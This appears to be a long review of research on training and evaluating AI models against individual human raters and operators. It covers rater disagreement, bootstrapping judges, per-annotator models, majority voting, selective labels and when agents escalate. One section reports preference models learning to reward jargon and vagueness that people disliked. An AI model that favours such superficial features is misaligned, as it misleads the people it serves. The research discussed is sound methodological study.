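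A model can pass with the whole panel and still fail with some groups of raters. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Stable opinions and acceptable answers

Comparing a model with the majority label can hide disagreement that comparing it with each rater would show. If seven of ten moderators would remove a comment, a model that removes it is scored as correct, although it disagrees with the other three. Some of those three may have made a mistake, while others may firmly believe the comment should stay.

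*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) tries to separate annotators' random slips from their stable disagreements. It estimates how consistently each annotator would repeat an answer, uses this to remove the slips, and compares the model with each annotator's stable opinion. For a model that detects toxic comments, this reduced the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. The correction depends on how well we know each person's consistency, which few studies measure directly.

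Sometimes a rater thinks more than one answer is acceptable, and a form that allows only one can't record that opinion, even if it is stable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of the paper on rating indeterminacy. They focus on AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems.

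Suppose 60% of nurses think a patient must be escalated, and the other 40% think either escalating or waiting is reasonable, but the form allows only one answer. A model that answers "escalate" would match 60% of the nurses if the second group all tick "wait", and 100% if they all tick "escalate", even though the nurses' opinions are the same in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as a product of three things: the sets of answers that raters find acceptable, the errors they make in reporting those sets, and how they choose when they must pick one. They suggest asking raters to mark every reasonable answer. In an experiment with five commercial models judging toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

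Their analysis assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and choose between acceptable answers in the same way. The second assumption fails if one operator escalates whenever in doubt and another waits.

### Benchmarks that publish both figures

Some developers of AI benchmarks now report how often human experts agree with each other alongside the results for an automated grader. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two experts gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. An automated grader matched an expert about 66% of the time, which is far from perfect agreement but only about 5 percentage points below the rate between experts.

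HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, tests answers to health questions. Physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met particular criteria, and OpenAI scored both against other physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of one more physician from the same group, but both comparisons treat physicians' opinions as the standard.

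### Why matching people does not establish correctness

If a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, it can probably replace one of them on similar cases without making the group's answers less consistent. A model that exceeds human agreement may be better than a typical rater, but it can also do this just by giving the majority answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models, so a model gets no credit for being right when most of the panel is wrong.

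Agreement can be a good guide to accuracy when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on images with known contents, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

There is no such assurance in triage. Suppose three nurses all underrate the urgency of the same ten patients out of 100, and agree with each other on 92% overall. A model that repeats their mistake could match each of them on 95%, while a model that rates those ten patients correctly can match them on at most 90% and could fail the test as a result. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human raters.

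The problem is even harder when there is only one operator to compare with. Calderon and colleagues describe a single-expert version of their test, which a model passes if it matches the expert better than non-experts do. An agent that copied all the expert's idiosyncrasies would do very well, because the test counts the expert's answers as correct.

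## Training experiments: what a model learns from one person

If we score a model only against the expert who trained it, we can't tell whether it learned good judgment or copied that expert's habits. To tell the difference, we need at least one more person with the same qualifications. Suppose an AI agent learns when to escalate security alerts from operator A's decisions, and operator B does the same job. The agent has inherited A's habits if, on new alerts, it agrees with A more than with B and differs from B in the same direction as A does.

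### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 new alerts with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. A means to escalate every alert above 0.3, but on a random 10% of alerts she does the opposite. B escalates every alert above 0.5, without error. Their thresholds conflict on the 200 alerts between 0.3 and 0.5, so there they agree only on the 20 where A makes an error. They agree on 720 of the other 800, which brings overall agreement to 74%.

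Because A's slips are random, she still escalates 90% of alerts just above 0.3 and 10% of those just below. With enough examples, a model trained on her decisions can learn the threshold of 0.3 exactly, without reproducing the slips.

| | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | | 74% |
| Model trained on A | 90% | 80% |
| Model trained on B | 74% | 100% |

The model trained on A agrees with B 80% of the time, compared with 74% for A herself, because training removed only her slips. A's 260 disagreements with B consist of 210 extra escalations and 50 missed ones, while the model's 200 disagreements are all extra escalations. A manager who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that training had cured some of A's bad habits.

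The experiment includes a model trained on B because people differ in consistency. If A slipped on 25% of alerts, the model trained on her would agree with her on 75% and with B on 80%, so it would seem more like B even though it had A's exact threshold. The model trained on B would agree with A on only 65%. A's slips affect both models' agreement with her equally, so the ten-point difference must come from the training.

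The test doesn't show whether A's threshold is a fault. If missing an attack does far more harm than wasting an hour, A's threshold of 0.3 may be better than B's. A threshold is also easy to correct after training, like the high one that caused most of the Venice dispatch nurse's disagreement with the experts. If an operator always distrusts one supplier's software, the habit the model learns is harder to find.

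### Simple models that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists were training models on individual judges decades before language models existed. They call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings made by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality questionnaire results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scale scores. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to check the formulas afterwards.

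Of the 29 formulas, 25 correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologists they copied. The gain was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the remaining patients, 72% still did better than their psychologist.

Goldberg explains the gain with the lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd published in 1964 and Tucker reformulated the same year. In its simple form, already used above, a judge's correlation with the outcome is roughly G × Rₑ × Rₛ: the fit between policy and world, the predictability of the outcome, and the judge's consistency. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its correlation is G × Rₑ. The full version also has a term for knowledge that a linear formula can't express:

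gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

C is the correlation between what the linear formulas leave unexplained in the judgments and in the outcomes. It is positive if a psychologist correctly reads meaning in a combination of scores that a weighted sum misses. In Goldberg's data, G averaged 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing the psychologists' inconsistency raised the correlation with outcomes by about 0.07, and losing their non-linear knowledge lowered it by about 0.05.

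G is the same for the judge and the formula, so the formula keeps the judge's policy, whether good or bad. The most accurate psychologist's judgments had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses, which rose to about 0.42 with the formula. The least accurate psychologist's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.16, so copying did not narrow the gap between the two. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

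However, Goldberg's study couldn't have detected a habit like A's threshold. The psychologists had to spread their ratings over 11 steps in fixed proportions, so none of them could call more patients psychotic than a colleague did. Even if they could have, correlation wouldn't have shown the difference.

The formulas' success is also weaker evidence of the psychologists' skill than it seems. From actual diagnoses, researchers had derived a rule that adds three of the scale scores and subtracts two others. It reached 0.44, higher than the formula of any psychologist in the study. Dawes discusses such unit weights in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, including their use to choose a bullet for the Denver police. If almost any consistent rule does well when it counts each score in the right direction, a formula can beat the judge it models without capturing much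 that is specific to that judge.

### When the copy does worse

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks for *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis later published in 2008. In the working paper, replacing a judge with a linear model produced an average gain of 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The two groups were about equally consistent, but they differed in C, the correlation between what linear models miss in the judgments and what they miss in the outcomes. C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts apparently had more knowledge that a linear formula would miss.

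Only 27 tasks involved experts, and many of the laboratory tasks given to novices had no non-linear pattern to find. The gains are calculated as G × Rₑ minus the judge's correlation rather than measured on new cases, which makes the models look better than they are.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback and found no clear effect of expertise. Models still did better than judges overall, but individual results varied widely. In Dawes's study of one committee's decisions on 111 graduate school applicants, the model's correlation with later faculty ratings was 0.06 higher than the committee's. For clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests, the model's correlation was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than theirs. Each clinician saw only 30 patients, very few for estimating the weights of ten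 cues.

Models also lose their advantage when judges have to work out the cues for themselves, because much of the skill in such tasks is in seeing the cues rather than weighing them. A triage formula might include "looks unwell" as a cue, for example, but a nurse has to look at the patient to decide whether it applies.

A large language model isn't restricted to a linear formula, so it could keep more of an expert's non-linear knowledge, and also more of the expert's peculiarities. A formula with 11 weights can't include a rule about farmers with chest pain unless someone made occupation one of the cues, but a model that reads the whole referral letter could learn the rule.

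In an early language-processing experiment, reported in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky had seven students mark simple noun phrases in newspaper sentences and trained a separate system on each student's work. The students' accuracy (F1) against an expert reference ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and each system scored close to the student who had trained it. Ngai and Yarowsky treat the student's accuracy as effectively an upper bound for the system, but Goldberg's results show that this isn't a general rule. The scores also reflect only how many mistakes each system made, so a system could match its student's score while making different mistakes.

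### Eleven consultants, eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct medical experiment on this question. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each labelled the same 60 hourly snapshots of patients. Each snapshot contained the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen they were receiving, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The labels ran from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability).

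The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from patients who would leave intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who would die within the hour.

The models often disagreed. Pairwise κ averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The mean was 0.21 for patients about to be discharged and 0.28 for patients about to die. Other kinds of model gave similar results, so the choice of random forests doesn't explain the disagreement.

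The models also relied on different measurements. In deciding whether to rate a patient A, consultant 4's model relied most on the dose of noradrenaline, and consultant 2's on the oxygen the patient was receiving. Some of the consultants' habits in using the scale also carried over to their models, including those of consultants 2 and 8.

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's labels that were C | 3.3% | 36.7% |
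| Model's answers in Bern that were C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Consultant's labels that were E | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Model's answers in Bern that were E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Each model predicted its own consultant's labels fairly well when tested on labels held back from training. Yet on the Bern records the two models agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.27. Each model seems to have learned its consultant's way of rating, at least in how readily the consultant used the middle and the end of the scale.

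### How much of the divergence is real?

All 11 consultants labelled the same patients, so differences between the models must come from the labels, not from one consultant having seen sicker people. But no consultant labelled a snapshot twice, so we don't know which differences in the labels were stable opinions and which were slips. Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to include repeated cases in future work.

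With so few cases, a single mistaken label can matter a great deal. Consultant 8 gave the E label to only one patient, or 1.7% of the total. If that label was a mistake, or if one more patient had seemed a little worse that day, the model might have labelled the sickest patients in Bern quite differently. Models can also disagree when the consultants they learned from do not. The models matched between 50% and 77% of their own consultant's held-back labels. Suppose two consultants had the same policy, and each one's model reproduced it on 65% of new records, with independent errors spread evenly over the other four labels. The two models would agree on only about 45% of records. Real models trained on the same 60 patients would probably share some errors and so agree more often than that.

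One way to check whether the divergence between consultants is real would be to train several models for each consultant on different random subsets of the 60 cases. If two models of the same consultant agreed at about 0.25, the divergence would mean very little, but if they agreed at 0.6, most of it would be real.

The consultants also never labelled the Bern records. So the study shows how much the models differ from each other, but not whether consultant 2's model agrees with consultant 2 more than with consultant 8 on new patients. A few of the consultants could have settled this by labelling a hundred of those records.

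### Majority votes and learnable experts

Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained models on majority votes. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants reached an F1 of 0.254 in Bern. Another reached 0.438 using only the most "learnable" consultants, those whose own models predicted their held-back labels with an F1 above 0.7. The researchers conclude that it is better to take the vote without consultants whose labels a model can't learn.

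The scoring makes this conclusion shaky. Each record gets one answer, so this kind of F1 is the share of correct answers. The only correct answers were A for patients about to be discharged and E for patients about to die. A model that answered A for everyone would have scored 0.50, higher than both.

The consultants had judged how ill patients were, not what would happen to them within the hour. A patient who is well enough for an ordinary ward can still deserve a B, and a patient can die of a brain injury while drugs keep the circulation steady. Under this scoring, a model does better simply by using the ends of the scale more. The models of consultants 2 and 4, whose judgements were among the easiest to learn, also correctly identified the most discharges. The smaller panel may have done better because those consultants gave A's more readily.

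A second analysis supports this suspicion. It averaged simpler models' answers over each patient's last five hours and used a more forgiving conversion, counting an average of C or better as a discharge and D or worse as a death. The smaller panel's lead then nearly disappeared. The correlation between learnability and accuracy in Bern was 0.51 in the original analysis and −0.51 with the forgiving conversion, but with only 11 consultants, either figure could easily be due to chance.

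Learnability is a doubtful guide to the quality of a consultant's labels. A model could perfectly learn the labels of a consultant who labelled every patient B. The measure favours consistency and simple rules. An expert who notices an unusual combination of signs may score badly because 60 examples are too few for a model to learn the combination.

### A separate language model for each annotator

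In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two small open language models, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), on individual annotators. For each annotator, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

In one dataset, four annotators labelled every pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained each answer in writing. Their pairwise κ was between 0.31 and 0.41, so there was plenty of disagreement to learn from. In the other dataset, four annotators scored how closely two texts matched in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5.

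| Share of the target annotator's answers matched | Qwen3, sentence pairs | Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Qwen3, similarity scores | Llama 3.2, similarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the annotator | 47% | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| Prompt with 50 examples and a written profile | 55% | 41% | 42% | 27% |
| Separate adapter | 64% | 51% | 45% | 45% |

Part of the adapters' gain must come from learning the task itself. An adapter trained on annotator 1 would probably get better at predicting annotator 2 as well. The main results give each adapter's accuracy only for its own annotator, so they don't show how much of the improvement was specific to that annotator. We also can't tell how close 64% is to the limit without knowing how often the annotators would give the same answers if asked again.

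Chen and colleagues made a crossed comparison for answers and explanations together. They trained a classifier on the annotators' own work to recognise who had written a group of answers. They then measured how much more strongly it attributed the output of annotator 1's adapter to annotator 1 than it did the other adapters' output. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means as recognisable as the real person, the sentence-pair adapters scored 0.86 and 0.95.

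Some of this is writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might". When the researchers removed the features that such habits could predict, the human annotators were still easy to recognise, but some differences among the generated answers weakened. An agent trained only on an operator's "approve" and "refuse" clicks would have no explanations to imitate.

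The annotators' habits were hard to see in single answers. A classifier identified the human author of a sentence-pair answer 57% of the time from one answer, but 96% of the time when it averaged 50. Another language model classified the adapters' answers one at a time by which of the four annotators each most resembled. It was right 28% to 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. With the similarity scores, it was right 51% of the time. Someone who spot-checks a few of an agent's decisions is therefore unlikely to notice whose habits it has learned, even if those habits are obvious over a month of work.

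The researchers also strengthened the imitation with further training that rewarded each adapter for favouring its own annotator's answer over a colleague's answer on the same case. In the sentence-pair dataset, they paired only answers with the same label, so the answers differed only in their explanations. The outputs became more recognisable, but label accuracy hardly changed. The researchers warn that such training can exaggerate a person's quirks.

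### Learning one team's conventions

A model can also learn the judgment of a team. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and specialists who classify recordings as normal or abnormal usually agree on 82% to 88% of them. When the best models reached nearly 90% accuracy on a widely used dataset from Temple University Hospital, some researchers suspected that this was the limit. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues then reached 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024).

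Their explanation is that a panel had agreed on the dataset's labels, and a model can learn to reproduce one panel's judgment even if specialists elsewhere would disagree with that panel. Their models reached only about 87% on a broader set of 26,504 recordings, with labels taken from the hospital's clinical reports.

The drop from 99% to 87% exaggerates the effect of having a single panel, because the models differed too. In the team's earlier work, a model similar in design to the one used on the broader set scored 93.3% on the panel's recordings, so a fairer estimate of the drop is about six percentage points. Part of this may come from the choice of cases, since curators picked the panel's recordings for their relevance to the task, while the broader set included nearly everything.

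The 99.0% result shows that the usual agreement between specialists doesn't limit how closely a model can match the panel on this dataset, but it doesn't establish that the model learned anything specific to the panel. No outside specialists classified the same test recordings, and they might have agreed with the panel on 98% of them. The panel's labels in a later release matched the original clinicians' reports completely, which suggests that many of the cases were fairly clear.

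### How a slight lean becomes a rule

A model can also exaggerate the tendencies of the people it learns from. If an operator refuses 60% of one kind of request and nothing in the data helps predict which ones, a model agrees with her most often by refusing all of them.

Something similar happens in preference models, which developers train on people's choices between two AI answers and then use to train or grade chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train several such models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

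The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. On average, the added features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with the preferences of a model trained on the human choices (0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

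Lists are a weaker example. The models preferred them 89.5% of the time, but most of the people did too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

These models learned from many people, and the people who judged the rewritten pairs weren't the ones who had supplied the training choices. Long, technical answers may often have been better in the training data, and the models could have learned to reward length and jargon instead of whatever made those answers good. That could explain some of the effect without any bias in the labellers. An agent trained on one operator could make the same mistake. If she usually approves requests with a detailed justification because the people who write them are careful, the agent may learn to approve anything with a long justification.

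Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples in which the answer with the added feature was the wrong choice. This reduced conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method requires knowing which habit to look for.

### Slips that lean one way

In the worked example, A's slips disappear because they are random, but real slips may not be random. An operator tired at the end of a night shift might dismiss alerts that she would have escalated when rested, and almost never make the opposite mistake.

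*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how preference models would be affected if raters' states, such as stress or distress, shifted their choices. It presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of its own. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of a given answer by δ, the average chance of that answer changes by *f* × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a change of 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

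Hiring more people doesn't remove it either if they work under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make their answers less independent. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and answers within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

With a single operator, nobody else's labels dilute the effect of her mistakes. Suppose backup systems produce most of their alerts at night, when operator A is tired and dismisses too many. An agent trained on her decisions could learn to dismiss backup alerts at any hour, even though A doesn't do this during the day. Even if nothing in the data reveals the time, mistakes in one direction can shift the threshold the agent learns, because A is often undecided near her own threshold and a small bias there changes which answer she gives more often.

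Testers in Anthropic's sessions refused fewer dangerous commands as the sessions went on, which may be a real example of such slips if fatigue was the cause. An agent trained on their approvals would have learned mostly from people who had missed the danger.

### Agents that learn from one operator's approvals

None of these training experiments gave an agent one operator's approvals or corrections and then compared it with both that operator and an equally qualified colleague. The closest evidence is from the work on sharing personal data with AI assistants, where a model predicted users' choices much better when given their earlier decisions. But we would expect that improvement whether the model had learned sensible distinctions between kinds of data or only that a particular user tends to say no.

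Approval logs make the inheritance test harder than it was for the alerts. If operators A and B each approve 97% of requests, an agent that approves everything matches both of them on 97%, and the test shows no sign of A's habits. A fair test would need many requests that at least one of them would refuse, and both would have to judge these without seeing the agent's answer. Learning from corrections adds another problem, because the operator may have agreed with a decision she left alone, or she may never have read it.

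The test also needs a check for sampling error, which the intensive-care study did not include. Researchers could split A's decisions at random and train one agent on each half. If those two agents disagree about as often as A's agent and B's agent do, the difference between A's and B's agents is not evidence that either learned anything particular to its operator.

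## Tests of pooling, outcome labels and escalation

When operators disagree, a team has to decide what its agent will learn. It can pool the operators' decisions, check them against later events, have the agent ask a person about difficult cases, or pick one operator and accept her habits. Most tests of these approaches come from games, courts and content moderation.

### What a majority vote removes

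Suppose three analysts each judge 80% of alerts correctly and make their errors independently. Their majority answer is right about 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them misjudge the same alert. Voting therefore works well against occasion noise, such as one tired analyst's slip, and against a habit that only one analyst has, but it requires three decisions for every alert.

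Voting can make shared errors worse. If each analyst judges only 40% of backup alerts correctly, a majority vote of three will judge about 35% correctly, and a majority vote of hundreds will almost always be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Even a mild correlation between votes limits how much adding voters helps. With a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones.

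A vote also overrules anyone who knows something the others don't. If only one of three analysts knows that an odd-looking login belongs to a contractor, the other two outvote her. Leaving people out is risky too, because the advantage can be doubtful, as it was with the smaller panel of intensive-care consultants.

A different kind of check may help more than extra votes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the most common of 16 AI answers to each of 150 competition math questions. When that answer was wrong, the right one was often not among the 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running a program to calculate the answer corrected more errors than it introduced.

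### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

A model trained on many people's decisions can produce something like their majority vote without being designed to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against a chess program.

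The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that picks each move as often as the players it learned from will do only as well as their average, so it can't beat the best of them. Always picking the most common move leaves out the blunders that only a few players make. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

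The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make varied mistakes that cancel out, while stronger players' moves are more alike. Their data fit this, since moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 dataset. But they compared only three datasets, and a small model with no board input may be unable to play above about 1500.

The paper also proves that a low temperature lets a model outperform a single expert who is right except for random slips. This happened with operator A's slips in the worked example, but a low temperature does not correct a stable habit like her low threshold.

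*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right one was still the most common. A yes/no decision has only one wrong answer, so the majority would be wrong if experts were right only 20% of the time.

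Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who were reliable only in their own areas. A model could still become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. More of the model's data on each topic then came from the specialist than from everyone else. A security team meets this condition if it sends each alert to the analyst who knows that system, but not if it sends alerts to whoever is on shift.

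Another option is to estimate each person's skill and give more weight to the more skilled people. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested this on demonstrators whose true skill was known. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When everyone's skill was between 0.05 and 0.15, the initial estimates were off by about 0.1 on most tasks, which is about as large as the skill levels themselves. The method is least reliable when nearly everyone is bad at the task, though further training corrected many of the resulting mistakes.

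### Keeping operators separate

Pooling treats a stable difference of opinion as an error. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that keeps opinions separate by predicting how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men with various political views, and the system combines the predicted ratings of annotators who fit that description.

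Gordon and colleagues tested their model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. A version given annotators' demographic groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about individuals, which suggests that demographic groups are a poor guide to how a particular person will rate.

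The method also predicted the average rating of ten people better than the standard model did, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41. It had the advantage of using data on which ten people had rated each comment. This information is useful in a small team, where the answer can depend on who is working.

When 16 online moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the system's classifications changed. This shows how much the classifications depend on whose opinions count, but not whether the new ones were better.

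The main practical difficulty in predicting individual annotators' labels is getting enough data from each annotator. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared several methods in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*. Models with a shared text encoder but a separate final layer for each annotator did worse on all three datasets than a model that predicted only the majority label, although only one of the gaps was large. Many annotators had supplied too few labels to train their own layer. A shared final layer with a small adjustment for each annotator did better. On one dataset of offensive tweets, the F1 scores were 61.9 for separate layers, 66.8 for the majority model and 69.7 for the shared layer.

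A team of five operators with thousands of decisions each wouldn't have this problem. It would still need to record who made each decision, and someone would have to choose the jury.

### Learning from what happened later

None of these methods can show whether an operator's unusual rule is expertise or a bad habit, but later events sometimes can. For example, a US judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail is supposed to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that behaviour from court records rather than to copy the judges' decisions.

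In their simulation, using predicted risk to decide which defendants to release could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by 42% without more crime. The researchers also trained a model on the judges' decisions and concluded that judges treat irrelevant details as informative. An agent trained to copy those decisions could have learned to do the same.

A judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it in terms of probabilities. We want P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome Y given the record X, but the data only give P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among people whom a judge released.

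Suppose half the defendants with a certain record have relatives in the courtroom, which the record doesn't mention. The judge releases only those defendants, and 10% of them miss their trial. If the judge had released the others, 40% of them would have missed theirs. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 10% chance of missing trial for anyone with this record. If the court then releases everyone with this record, 25% will miss trial.

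The same problem affects lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a lending algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. An AI agent's approval log similarly lacks outcomes for the commands an operator refused, because those commands never ran.

Disagreement between operators can help when outcomes are missing. Suppose courts assign cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict colleague releases 80. We know how all 90 behaved. An algorithm can choose ten of them to jail, and we can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing any outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on such random assignment, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between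 decision-makers to train models as well as test them. But if every operator refuses a certain kind of request, there are no outcomes to learn from for that kind.

One way to handle those cases is to trust the experts when they all agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines outcomes with these unanimous judgments, and its real-world example is the screening of calls to a child-abuse hotline. In simulations, the method did best in every scenario except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode. The danger is that experts can agree because they share a bias, which is also the weakness of majority voting.

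In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five ways of handling cases in which Pennsylvania courts denied bail. They discuss how each performs and whether it is legally legitimate.

Outcomes are most useful for correcting stable errors of fact, including those that a whole team shares. They can't settle how much crime jailing one more person must prevent to be justified, and judges may care about things the algorithm ignores. The available outcome may also be a poor measure of the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites placement in foster care, which researchers see only for families that officials investigated. Placement is itself an official's decision, so a model that predicts it may still be learning officials' habits.

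Outcomes can show which individuals' judgment is worth following. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. A majority vote would have overruled the few judges who may have known something useful.

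### When an agent should ask

An agent can also leave some decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for when it should. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer is right, *c*ₐ the cost of asking and *c*ₑ the cost of an error. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ on average, and asking always costs *c*ₐ. Acting is cheaper if

*p* > 1 − *c*ₐ/*c*ₑ

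If an error is twice as bad as asking a question, the agent should act when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and at fifty times it is 98%. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points acts as if the threshold were ten points lower.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four main tasks taken from records of human behaviour, such as approving loans and labelling toxic comments. The model predicted what the person had chosen, then decided whether to act on its prediction or escalate. A prediction counted as right if it matched the person's choice, a standard that suits an agent working for one operator. In most of the tests, the model also read a sentence stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind.

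The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of cases even if it were certain to be right. The researchers hadn't told the models how bad an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a team that swapped GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini could get far fewer questions from its agent without changing any policy. Newer models may have quite different thresholds.

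The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the sentence about accuracy, their escalation rates implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%.

Telling a model that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question helped most when the model could also reason at length. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower penalty 62% of the time at first, 64% when told this ratio, and 79% when it could also reason at length. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%.

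Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked even better. It was trained on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the sentence, calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from asking. The model then chose the option with the lower expected loss almost every time, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

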